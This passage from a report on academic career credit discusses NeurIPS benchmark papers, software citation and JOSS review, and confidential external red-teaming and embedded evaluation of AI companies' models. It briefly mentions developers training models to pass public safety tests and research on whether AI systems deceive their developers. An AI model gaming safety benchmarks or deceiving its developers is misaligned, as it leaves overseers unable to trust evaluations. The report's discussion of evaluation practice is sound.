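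Written rules mostly favour the candidate. For example, the Colorado Springs definition of a "significant" publication does not distinguish between conference tracks, so a NeurIPS benchmark paper could qualify through the venue's prominence or the paper's citations.

If anyone gives a datasets and benchmarks paper less weight, it would more likely be someone close to the candidate's field. A biologist on a university-wide committee will see a paper in the NeurIPS proceedings and has no reason to ask which track it was in. But the biologist will also read external letters from machine learning professors, who know the track exists, may remember when it accepted 36% of submissions, and may still think of algorithms as the serious work.

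An assistant professor appointed in 2021 comes up for review in about 2026 or 2027, and may have a paper in the track's first-year proceedings, which were published separately. Readers could mistake that volume for a workshop collection, so it would help if the candidate's CV explained how the track reviewed its papers.

### What the paper leaves out

TruthfulQA is a test built on popular misconceptions, and a separate conference paper records its idea, the design of its questions and the first results. The paper also gives later users something to cite, which lets researchers receive the usual academic credit for a benchmark released on a website.

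The paper cannot record the maintenance that the benchmark needs after publication. Accepted answers may go out of date. The questions may also end up in models' training data, a problem called contamination, which can raise the models' scores without making them more truthful. If the makers replaced fifty faulty questions next year, most users would probably still cite the 2021 paper, and its citation count would not reflect the new work. A student who joined the project to replace those questions would get no credit from the citations.

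NeurIPS rules tie approval to one version, since reviewers can vouch only for what they saw. If authors alter a dataset after the deadline in a way that invalidates the reviews, NeurIPS may remove the paper from the conference or its proceedings. The track's founders made authors responsible for later maintenance, but the peer-review decision comes before nearly all of that work, so a candidate whose benchmark later disappears still has the paper. Vanschoren acknowledged that quite a few of the track's datasets and benchmarks are no longer accessible, often because their makers had given too little attention to hosting and upkeep.

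A second version can sometimes earn a second paper. The NeurIPS guidelines for 2026 recognize the redesign of benchmarks, and they accept as original any analysis that reveals new properties of an existing test. The Computing Research Association's 2025 guidance left open when maintenance becomes a new contribution. The NeurIPS guidelines give a practical answer, which is that it does when reviewers find something original in it. Fixing fifty faulty questions would probably not be enough, but showing that they had changed which models looked most truthful might be.

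Peer review gives less credit for a safety benchmark's private test questions than for its public ones, even though the private ones are more likely to stay useful. Keeping some questions secret is one of the better defences against contamination, and it matters particularly in safety research because a developer could train a model to behave well on a public test. But NeurIPS requires the main contribution to be the part of the dataset that authors release. They may describe a private set in the paper, but it does not count as the contribution under review.

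### Easy credit and weak benchmarks

If building a benchmark reliably leads to a NeurIPS paper, researchers may build benchmarks that nobody needs or that measure the wrong thing. Submissions to the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track quadrupled between 2021 and 2025. According to NeurIPS, 84% of the papers accepted to the track in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation, so researchers were still rewarded mainly for making new tests.

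When the organizers surveyed participants after the 2025 decisions, 11% of the reviewers who replied said they had judged only the papers and had not directly inspected the datasets. Only 155 of 2,680 reviewers responded, and those who did may well be more conscientious than the rest, so the true share could be higher. In the same survey, 58% of the 851 authors who replied thought the new requirements had made reviews fairer or more thorough, while 25% said review quality needed to improve. Some complained that reviewers cared more about new methods than about real-world usefulness.

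Vanschoren says around 3% of labels are wrong in many datasets, and 6% in ImageNet, the 2009 image collection that researchers used for years to compare vision systems. He also says that correcting the ImageNet labels allowed a smaller model to overtake a larger one.

He also describes a study that points the other way. It used ImageNot, a collection with as many images and categories as ImageNet but entirely different pictures and noisier labels. Models scored lower on ImageNot but ranked in the same order. So it is unclear how much labelling errors matter for deciding which model is better. But AI safety often needs more than a ranking. A regulator who asks whether a model refuses dangerous requests often enough needs the actual refusal rate, and mistakes in the test directly affect that figure.

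Even a prominent benchmark with problems written by specialists can need large corrections. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) reports an update to FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for AI systems maintained by the research organization Epoch AI. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems across the benchmark, and Tier 4, the hardest level, went from 50 problems to 43. Finding the errors took substantial work of the kind that an academic maintainer would often have to list under service.

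These cases do not show that academic credit causes weak benchmarks. ImageNet appeared twelve years before the NeurIPS track, and Epoch AI is not a university department that grants tenure. Researchers also relied on poor benchmarks when they got very little credit for building better ones, which was the original complaint of the track's founders.

The track has become more demanding as it has grown. Its acceptance rate fell by about eleven percentage points between 2022 and 2024, and its hosting rules should at least stop authors from publishing data that nobody can open. The track also publishes audits of other people's datasets and evaluations, so a researcher can now earn credit for exposing a bad benchmark. But the organizers have not shown that the newer benchmarks are more valid. NeurIPS concedes that the track still lacks a shared framework for assessing impact, and has suggested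 that papers might include a section on "demonstrated impact". A paper introducing a new benchmark will have little to report there, because other groups have not yet had time to use it.

A tenure committee can reasonably treat a benchmark paper's acceptance as evidence that specialists found the work sound and promising. The committee would learn more about the benchmark itself from a referee who has run it, the kind of referee the Computing Research Association recommended for artifacts in 1999.

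### Benchmarks that wear out before the review

AI systems can also improve so quickly that a benchmark stops being useful before its maker comes up for tenure. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath's Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Some 14 months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The comparison is approximate because the first score is from the original 50 problems and the second is from the corrected 43.

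Academic procedure moves more slowly. For the 2026 conference, authors submitted papers by 6 May and were due to hear decisions on 24 September. That wait alone is about a third of Tier 4's useful life. At the University of Virginia, referees write their letters in the summer before the sixth-year vote. If an assistant professor released a benchmark at the start of her third year and it lasted as long as Tier 4, it would have been saturated for more than a year and a half by the time the referees wrote their letters.

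A benchmark's creator keeps the credit she has already earned when the benchmark saturates, because the paper stays in the proceedings and its citations stay in the record. A test that systems failed at first and later passed is evidence of a real change, and a successor with harder questions may reuse its design. The NeurIPS call for 2026 treats the study of saturation as a publishable subject, so a benchmark's saturation can lead to another paper.

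Publishing a benchmark as a peer-reviewed paper helps most if other groups adopted the benchmark while it was still hard. If the leading models pass the test before anyone outside the candidate's group has used it, the paper will have few citations, and a reader from another field could easily take it for a failure. Only a referee who followed the subject closely at the time can explain what happened.

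One mathematics benchmark cannot show how long benchmarks normally last. AI companies compete openly on mathematics, and few safety tests attract as much effort. Most older fields of machine learning had the opposite problem, with researchers settling on fewer and fewer datasets. Vanschoren thinks benchmarks for language models may be a recent exception because they saturate so quickly. A department that formed its expectations in the ImageNet years may look for one dataset with a decade of steadily rising citations, but a good safety researcher might instead have built three tests in six years, two of which are now obsolete.

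Saturation is also harder to interpret in safety work than in mathematics. When every leading model passes a test for harmful advice, the models may have become safer, or their developers may have trained them on questions very similar to those in the test. A candidate who investigates which happened has a stronger research claim than one who only adds harder questions, and the 2026 track has a category for that work.

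## Credit for research software

Tenure committees already know how to count a benchmark paper at NeurIPS. A software library is harder to publish there because it may contain no new method, even if hundreds of studies depend on it. Scientists who write software have tried to get credit for it by making it citable, like a paper, and by asking funders and universities to accept it as a research product in its own right.

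### Making software citable

In September 2016 a working group of FORCE11, an organization that promotes better scholarly communication, published the Software Citation Principles. *Software Citation Implementation Challenges* (2019) lists six of them: importance, credit and attribution, unique identification, persistence, accessibility and specificity. Importance, the principle that matters most for tenure, is that software is "a legitimate and citable product of research", as *Software Citation in Theory and Practice* (2018) words it. Credit and attribution means that a citation should acknowledge everyone who contributed to the software.

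Under the remaining principles, a citation needs a unique identifier, a record that outlives the software, a way to reach the code, and the exact version used. Two releases of an evaluation tool may score the same model differently, so a reader cannot know from the tool's name alone which test the researchers ran.

A developer can meet most of these requirements in an afternoon. The first step is to add a citation file, usually named CITATION.cff, which gives the authors, title and version in a form that both people and programs can read. Some software indexes check for this file, and Ecosyste.ms' *review-of-software-publication-checklist* page lists it among the signs that a project is scientific. The second step is to deposit each release in an archive such as Zenodo, which keeps a copy and issues a digital object identifier (DOI), the kind of permanent identifier that journals give articles.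 By 2018 software had more than 50,000 DOIs, over 60% of them issued since the first preprint of the principles.

Those figures count deposits, and a deposit helps a career only if other people cite it. Citation counts already influence hiring, promotion and funding, and *Research Software Sustainability and Citation* (2021) explains that the intention is for software citations to give people and institutions a reason to look after software. A second FORCE11 group worked from 2017 to 2023 on putting the software citation principles into practice, according to *Don't mention it* (2024). *Advancing Software Citation Implementation (Software Citation Workshop 2022)* (2023) describes the principles as only a first step, with technical and cultural obstacles remaining.

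An archived release also does not show a committee whether the software is good, because Zenodo does not peer-review uploads. A DOI shows only that the software exists and who made it, so a candidate needs someone to have examined the software to demonstrate its quality.

### How a software journal reviews code

The *Journal of Open Source Software* (JOSS) opened in May 2016 to provide that examination. Smith, Niemeyer and colleagues (2017) say in *Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS)* that they designed it to work within science's existing system of rewards. According to the journal's web page *About the Journal of Open Source Software*, papers about software would be unnecessary in a perfect world, but papers are the currency of academic research. JOSS therefore publishes a very short paper that people can cite, while its reviewers concentrate on the software.

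Smith and colleagues illustrate the process with hdbscan, a library that sorts data into clusters. Leland McInnes submitted it on 26 February 2017, with the paper as a text file in the software's repository. After a routine check, a JOSS administrator opened a public discussion page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The editor, Daniel Katz, found a reviewer, Zhao Zhang. A bot then opened a second page for the review.

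Zhang used a checklist to assess whether hdbscan had an open-source licence, installed as the instructions said, did what its author claimed, and had adequate documentation and a way to test it. Author, reviewer and editor could discuss problems on the same web page, within minutes if they were online together. When Zhang had finished, Katz asked McInnes to archive the software, including any changes made during the review, and to post its DOI. The editor-in-chief, Arfon Smith, then produced the final paper, registered a separate DOI for it and closed the review, leaving the code and the paper each with a permanent record.

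The current procedure is much the same but uses a longer checklist. Under JOSS's *Review checklist*, reviewers also check whether the author list looks right and whether the paper compares the software with competing software. JOSS gives reviewers four to six weeks. In the journal's first year, the median time from submission to publication was 32 days, though one paper took 190 days. By May 2026, the journal had published over 3,500 articles and had about 500 submissions in or awaiting review, according to JOSS (2026).

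In one respect a JOSS paper is better evidence than most items on a CV, because a reviewer has had to install and use the software. Smith and colleagues say that reviewers at other journals that publish software might not even look at the code. JOSS reviews are also public, so a committee member who doubts the paper can read the reviewer's complaints and see what the author did about them.

A sceptic will still find reasons to discount a JOSS paper. It is only a page or two long and is not allowed to report new research results. The journal's website says that writing it should take no more than an hour if the software is already well documented, though it probably takes longer now that JOSS has added more sections. In the journal's first year, most papers had a single reviewer. JOSS also tries to improve submissions rather than reject them, and gives authors as long as they need for major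 revisions, so a candidate can't report a high rejection rate on a form like UT Austin's.

Diehl, Soneson and colleagues (2025), in *The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS)*, report that the journal's unusual process has impeded its inclusion in Web of Science, a commercial index of journals. This discourages researchers in systems such as Italy's, where promotion depends heavily on indexed publications. The computer science department in Colorado Springs does not require publications to be indexed. A JOSS paper would count there as one refereed publication, and enough citations could make it a "significant" one.

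Citations of research software may be hard to interpret. *Challenges of measuring the impact of software* (2018), a study of the statistics package lme4, examines how researchers cite the software in some articles and the paper about it in others. Someone may also cite a software paper for an idea in it without running the program. A candidate should therefore report the two counts separately.

JOSS credits maintenance somewhat better than a conference does. Its editors said in 2017 that they would publish a new paper for a major new version, or for a minor one with significant changes, and expected that the author list might change. A student who rewrote half of a library after its first paper could become an author of the second, but routine repairs would still earn no credit.

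The arrangement also leaves an old complaint unresolved. Simply Statistics' *Software as an academic publication* (2018) objects that developers have had to write and support their software and then write a paper about it, whereas nobody who proves a theorem is asked for a second document. The editors of JOSS more or less agree. In *JOSS's 2026 Updated Commitment to the Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure*, Katz and Smith (2026) write that the journal was originally meant as a temporary solution and that most of its volunteers would be happy to see software papers become unnecessary, which would require evaluators to change.

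### Asking evaluators to accept software itself

In 2009, Lou Hafer and Arthur Kirkpatrick made an early proposal for crediting software as scholarship. In *Assessing Open Source Software as a Scholarly Contribution*, they called it odd that academic computer scientists give distinctly more credit for a paper about software than for the software itself. They argued that this habit had outlived its historical reasons. Their proposal included a wider definition of scholarship and a standard bibliographic entry for an open-source contribution, with supplementary material and a process for reviewing it.

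They also distinguished explicit from implicit statements of contribution. Researchers normally state what is new in a paper's introduction but seldom do so in code, so a reader has to work it out from the design, which a historian on a university-wide committee cannot do. A fuller CV entry would state the contribution for that reader. It would also suit someone who wrote an important part of another person's library and so has no project of her own to list.

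The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much academic research in the United States, requires all its grant applicants to submit a short CV. From 14 January 2013, NSF renamed the CV's "Publications" section "Products", which could include data sets, software, patents and copyrights as well as publications. A version of the instructions kept by Purdue University allowed up to five products closely related to the proposed project and up to five others. Each had to be "citable and accessible", so applicants could list a software library only if they had released it in a form that others could cite.

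Medical research has made a similar change. For applications due on or after 25 January 2026, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires a common form that includes "key research products", according to NIH's *What Should I Know About the New Biographical Sketch Common Form?* (2026). Hermosura's (2025) instructions for the University of Hawaii's medical school list software, models and databases among the acceptable products.

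These forms determine what a grant reviewer sees, and universities need not copy them. They can still help a tenure case indirectly, because a well-used library may help to win a grant, and a department like the one in Colorado Springs sets funding targets for its research ratings. But with a list of ten, unlike an open-ended CV, an applicant may have to leave out a paper to include the library, and she will do that only if she expects reviewers to value the library more. Neither funder tells reviewers how to weigh the two.

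### Ten rules for universities

*Ten simple rules for recognizing data and software contributions* (Puebla, Ascoli and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed advice for universities, covering hiring as well as tenure and promotion.

| Rule | What the university should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Align the process with institutional values | Say in the faculty handbook that open data and software are eligible contributions |
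| 2. Learn from others | Study institutions that have already changed their rules, such as the University of Maryland |
| 3. Tailor job postings and handbooks | Invite people to list data and software, and provide a section for them |
| 4. Account for departmental needs | Adapt the rules to each field, and let candidates explain why they could not share something |
| 5. Guide committee members | Cover technical competence, innovation, service and teaching |
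| 6. Select a suitable committee | Include someone who can judge data and software, and ask external referees about both |
| 7. Ensure a dedicated review | Make at least one member responsible for assessing the data and software |
| 8. Articulate the metrics | Ask for an account of the work's importance, backed by figures on its use |
| 9. Use existing open tools | Recommend open sources of figures, and have candidates name the source they used |
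| 10. Share with the community | Check afterwards whether the changes worked, and publish what happened |

Puebla and colleagues support Rule 3 with an analysis of promotion documents, apparently the collection that Alperin and colleagues assembled. Of the 57 research-intensive universities, 37 mentioned software and only 9 mentioned data. Software appears in the written rules more often than its developers' complaints would suggest. But a mention may be a single word in a list of examples, and Puebla and colleagues say that the number and perceived impact of journal articles almost always outweigh these mentions.

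They also think the outcome depends as much on what committee members know about software as on the guidelines. If so, Rules 6 and 7 are the most useful of the ten. Following them takes little effort and does not require anyone to lower a standard. At Virginia, two or more members already study each dossier closely before the discussion, and the committee could ask one of them to install the candidate's library and report on it. Relying on a single reader carries some risk, because if that person is careless or dislikes the candidate's approach, nobody else in the room may know enough to object.

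The rules are less clear about maintenance. Rule 5 counts work for groups that promote open software as service, but does not specify how to classify three years of repairs to one's own library. Rule 8 comes closest, since it accepts the speed of bug fixes as a sign of quality. The rules also do not specify whether improving someone else's software should earn as much credit as starting one's own. Katz and Honeyman (2022) had already warned that a reward system modelled on papers favours new, independent projects, and they wanted measures that credit both kinds of work equally. In AI safety, the current incentive could easily lead researchers to build several poorly maintained evaluation tools when one good tool would be enough.

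The hardest question for a committee is how many papers a good software library can replace. Puebla and colleagues concede that there is "no 'simple rule'" for balancing the different parts of a record. They offer practical steps and some examples of changed guidelines, but no evidence that any university that followed the steps then voted differently. In November 2025, *Open Data In Neurophysiology* repeated the call for tenure committees to give proper credit to people who share and maintain software.

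### A separate career for software engineers

Universities can also reward software work by creating jobs whose main duty is writing software. One such job, research software engineer, combines professional programming with an understanding of research. The title came into use in Britain in 2012, and many universities now have groups of these engineers who work on other people's projects. Warrick Ball, a JOSS editor, holds such a post at the University of Birmingham. Research software engineers are usually professional staff without tenure.

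The argument for these posts is that they can reward work that a professor's evaluation misses. *Ten simple rules for starting (and sustaining) an academic data science initiative* describes software maintenance as "invisible" work, which counts for less than grants and papers, and urges universities to include it when they evaluate professional staff. An engineer's manager can reward her for making a library easy to install and answering questions promptly. These posts also help keep software maintained. The doctoral student who wrote a library will graduate, and an assistant professor facing review has good reason to neglect it, but an engineer can keep it running for as long as somebody pays her salary.

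The objection is that a university that employs engineers to write software may decide that professors should do other work. Virginia's data science school tends this way, since its rules credit a new library more clearly on the research track, which does not lead to tenure, than in a tenure case. The separate career also offers less independence, because engineers generally work on problems that others have chosen. A researcher with her own ideas about how to inspect a language model may find that the job that best rewards her code leaves her no time to pursue them.

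Designing an instrument is distinct from building it. A physicist who conceives a new detector gets research credit even though engineers assembled it, and a professor who works out what an interpretability library should measure has a similar claim. The person most at risk of losing credit is an assistant professor with no engineer, who does both jobs and doesn't distinguish them in the dossier. Nobody seems to have studied whether committees give professors less credit for software at universities that employ research software engineers, so the objection remains plausible but untested.

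### Safety tools built in universities

Most of the better-known safety tools from universities have papers. Bau's group presented its nnsight library in a paper at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning meeting. Stanford researchers and their collaborators described pyvene, a library for altering a model's internal activity, in a demonstration paper at a 2024 computational linguistics conference. HELM, Stanford's framework for running many evaluations on many models, has a 2023 journal paper with about fifty authors. A department that counts refereed publications would count all three, although a reader might discount a demonstration paper, and a HELM author would have to explain what she contributed.

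Other tools have a citable release. The non-profit group EleutherAI maintains the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks, and suggests citing a version archived on Zenodo. Academics contribute to it, and the archived release may be the only formal record of their contributions. An earlier collection of interpretability utilities from Bau, baukit, seems to have neither a paper nor an archived release. Researchers who used it could link to the repository, but citation counts do not normally include links in footnotes.

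Some of the tools that have no paper could get one through JOSS. An interpretability library with its own way of representing a model's internals would fit the journal well. JOSS would probably reject a small program that only sends the same questions to several companies' models, since it excludes minor utilities and "thin" clients for other people's services, however many laboratories use them.

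Some safety software should not be public at all. A program that automatically finds ways around a model's safeguards could help attackers, but keeping it private rules out publication in JOSS, which accepts only open-source work. In Rule 4, Puebla and colleagues mention "dual-use concerns", the risk that others will put research to harmful use. They suggest that candidates release what they safely can, such as a description of the software, and justify withholding the rest. The committee would still need a trusted referee who had seen the program run.

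### When code becomes cheap

Until recently, JOSS used effort as a rough test of scholarship. An earlier version of its *Review criteria* required a submission to represent at least three months of one person's work. Reviewers could judge this from the number of commits (saved changes to the code), authors and lines of code. Coding agents, AI systems that write and revise programs from plain-language instructions, have made all of these signs less reliable. Smith (2026) observed in *Preparing JOSS for a generative AI future* that programming that once took three months can now sometimes take three days, or even three hours.

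In January 2026 JOSS replaced the effort test with evidence of research impact, design thinking, good open-source practice and sustained development. *Review criteria* requires authors to explain the trade-offs they considered and why they built something new instead of contributing to an existing project. Authors must also show that others use the software or give solid grounds for expecting that they soon will, such as reproducible benchmark results. A project needs at least six months of public history, and the editor can reject it without a full review if nearly all its commits date from the few weeks before submission.

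The Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) allows authors to use AI but requires them to name the tools, say where they used them, and confirm that people checked the results and made the main design decisions. If a disclosure is inaccurate, the journal may notify the author's institution, which could hurt the author's tenure case.

Other software reviewers have responded differently. rOpenSci, whose review process JOSS originally adapted, introduced an AI policy in February 2026 without changing the range of software it accepts (*Software Review in the Era of AI*, 2026). At pyOpenSci, which reviews scientific Python software, Wasser, Brown and colleagues ask submitters for code that they understand, have tested and can maintain. Some developers have doubts about JOSS's policy. In a discussion that vmagnin started on a Fortran programmers' forum, one participant thought good software would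 meet most of the criteria anyway, but not necessarily the rule on development history if it was an academic project.

There is little data yet on how much research software AI systems write. In its May 2026 advertisement for a new editor-in-chief, JOSS described itself as a prime target for "vibe-coded" submissions, projects that someone produces in days with a language model, but it didn't say how many it had received. The compulsory disclosures should eventually allow a count of such submissions, though only of those whose authors disclose honestly.

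Because AI agents now write code, a tenure committee can learn very little about a candidate from ten repositories and 200,000 lines of it. Agents also write documentation and automated tests, so the presence of these files, which the Journal of Open Source Software (JOSS) still treats as good practice, proves less than it did. A record of checking whether the software is correct is harder to fake. An interpretability library that reads activity from the wrong part of a model can produce neat but false findings, and an evaluation framework that mistakes garbled answers for refusals will make a model look safer than it is. A candidate who compared her tool with an independent implementation, found such an error and corrected the published results has done work that a committee can recognize as research.

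Maintenance also becomes more informative about a researcher's expertise. Software for studying language models often breaks because new models have different internal structures, and someone has to decide what a measurement designed for older models means for newer ones. AI agents can do some of this work, but they also add to the rest. PKP, which develops software for journals, warns contributors that generative AI makes it easy to produce large volumes of confident-looking material that a project's maintainers then have to check. Choosing which contributions to reject may soon take more expertise than writing the first version of the software did, yet the Computing Research Association's guidance would still count much of this work as service.

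In 1994 the National Research Council told universities to expect fewer papers from people who built software, partly because making a program usable by strangers could take a year. A committee that believes an AI agent can now do this in a week may expect the usual number of papers. The candidate's best reply is to show how she spent the time, and a public record of design debates, failed validations and repairs would help.

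She has to start that record early. Suppose she develops a library privately and makes it public in January, when her tenure case at Virginia begins. Under the six-month rule, she could not submit it to JOSS until July, when the referees would already be writing their letters.

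## Evaluation, red-teaming and technical reports

When a professor tests a company's unreleased AI model, her tenure committee may have nothing to examine, whereas a member who doubted the value of a public software library could install it. The company owns the model, decides how long she can use it, and often has to approve whatever she writes about it. The research may be excellent, but her dossier can include only what the company allows her to disclose.

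### From the contract to the dossier

Outside assessors of OpenAI's models sign non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts that are relevant to tenure cases. One excerpt lets testers use their results in academic publications if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure".

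Confidential information includes the outputs of any model, version or snapshot that is still unreleased on the proposed publication date, and anything the tester discovered by using it. OpenAI gives outside teams early checkpoints, which are saved states of a model still in development. If the company never releases the checkpoint that a professor tested, her results could stay confidential long after the finished model goes on sale.

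Another excerpt, apparently from a different agreement, is less restrictive. It exempts academic publications from confidentiality if the results come from a generally available version of the model, and it ends most other confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. But two years is a third of a typical probationary period. An assistant professor who learned something in the autumn of her fourth year might not be free to discuss it until the autumn of her sixth, too late for the referees' letters.

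Submitting a dossier also discloses its contents to the referees, committees and administrators who read it. The contract terms can be confidential too, so a candidate may need permission to explain why an entry on her CV has no paper. She would do best to negotiate this before signing, with a clause that lets promotion reviewers read her findings in confidence. A company might accept a few professors as readers but object to referees from rival laboratories, whose letters the Computing Research Association wants universities to accept.

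Until the company approves the work for release, nobody outside the company can see it, appraise it or build on it, so it fails all three parts of the test of scholarship.

The findings may first appear in a system card, a document in which a company describes a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". One respondent to the same survey declined to name the outside organizations that carried out evaluations. A professor who worked for one of them could not point to a public record of that work.

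A professor's claim to credit also depends on what the company asked her to do. In what OpenAI calls an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods and reaches its own conclusion. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, did this when it estimated how long a task GPT-5 could complete. If she led such a project, she could present it as her own research.

OpenAI also commissions reviews of its methods. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it asked outside assessors to criticize its worst-case safety experiments over several weeks. It then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had rejected the others. The assessors' work resembles refereeing a journal article, which a school like Virginia's would probably count as service, but they can show publicly what changed because of their advice, and most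 referees cannot.

Other specialists try a model on tasks from their own field and answer survey questions about its usefulness. Their judgement may influence a decision to release the model, but in academic terms they are closer to study participants than to authors.

### Acknowledgement or authorship

Red teaming can involve so many people that individual contributions are no longer visible. OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers before launching GPT-4o, according to its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Together they spoke 45 languages and represented 29 countries, and they had access to versions of the model for several months.

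OpenAI thanked its expert testers by name in the March 2023 system card for GPT-4 and added that taking part did not mean endorsing the company's plans. A tenure committee can learn from such an acknowledgement that someone participated, but not what she found, how difficult it was to find, or whether the company changed the model as a result.

Signed sections or appendices would be a better way to credit testers than making them all authors. Authors normally take responsibility for a paper's conclusions, and someone who spent two weeks probing one weakness cannot vouch for a company's whole account of its model, and may not want to. In a signed section, she could describe her own methods and findings without endorsing the rest. If the company refuses, a short contribution statement that it agrees to confirm would at least give the committee more information than a name in a list.

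Individual credit is also hard to establish for tests by government institutes. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both institutes evaluated several versions of one of the company's safeguards and that the collaboration helped to strengthen its protections. An academic who had worked on those tests could quote Anthropic's judgement that the work was useful. But Anthropic credits the institutes, so she would need a letter from one of them to establish her part.

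### Published, but with parts missing

Some outside evaluators publish full reports under their own names. The examples OpenAI gives include METR's report on GPT-5 and a report on o1 by Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. OpenAI reviewed both for confidentiality and accuracy. That review may catch factual errors, but it does not replace peer review, because OpenAI has an interest in the findings and does not judge whether they add to knowledge.

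METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about what it leaves out. METR gave the participating companies a draft one week before publication and told them it was not asking for their approval. Redactions had nevertheless removed some interesting supporting details, and METR did not flag all of these in the text. METR says its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected how readily it challenged redactions. It also refrained from making some unflattering claims.

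The report is public, so it meets the first part of the test. It only partly meets the second, openness to critical appraisal, because critics cannot examine the missing evidence. Still, METR's account of its compromises helps readers decide how far to trust the conclusions, and an academic could include a similar account in her own report.

Evaluators given access by a company can still criticize it. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR read additional non-public material and concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this claim. The review is essentially a signed, public referee's report. A professor who wrote one could argue that it was research because it tested an important claim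 against evidence, but a tenure committee might still count it with her other refereeing.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get restricted use of a model, little information and little time, all of which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose a common way to describe the types and levels of access. In a dossier, such a description would help referees judge whether a modest result reflected the candidate's ability or limits on her access, such as having only three days with the model.

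Getting access may also require more preparation than it used to. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic asks every organization that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices, after incidents in test environments run by third parties. The precaution is reasonable, but complying may be harder for a small university group than for a specialist evaluator.

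The last of the test's three parts is whether other scholars can use the work. They cannot rerun an experiment on a checkpoint that the company has withdrawn, but they can reuse the method. An academic can protect herself by developing an evaluation method on public models and publishing it, perhaps in NeurIPS's Evaluations and Datasets track, before she applies it to a confidential model. Her later work for the company would then be evidence that someone had adopted the method, provided she had permission to mention it.

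### What embedded evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. These arrangements are mainly for specialist organizations, not professors, but an academic might be able to negotiate similar publication terms.

Both companies initially sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic became more flexible as negotiations went on. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

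NDTV reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessors, but cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic is developing three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level, although Anthropic has said it will consider broadening SecureBio's rights. Evaluators at the two higher levels can publish without approval but must accept certain redactions.

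On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The terms of the four agreements differ. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms, including a restriction on publishing what it learns from talking to staff. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for a six-week project starting in early December.

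| Evaluator | What the company can hold back | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Any publication, since approval is necessary | – |
| METR at Anthropic | Narrowly defined information, but not the findings on risks, incidents and practices | Whether it disputes a redaction |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; also facts from staff conversations, unless OpenAI attests to them or Apollo can establish them independently | How redactions or a refusal to attest affect its conclusions |
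| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

Goodfire's main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings as the work goes on. For a tenure candidate, that would be the riskiest of the four arrangements, because the most useful results could stay internal, leaving her with few publications.

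Publication may also have to wait. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before findings become public. A short delay protects users and does an academic little harm, but an open-ended one could last beyond her tenure review, so she would want the contract to set a date.

Many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls short of the access its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation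 and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment teams. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The most useful right for a professor to copy is the right to say what she had to leave out. A referee can judge an incomplete argument if its author can explain where the gaps are and how they affect the conclusion. Transluce will also give an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A university could similarly ask for one or two referees to read the full version under a confidentiality agreement and assess its quality in writing without revealing its contents.

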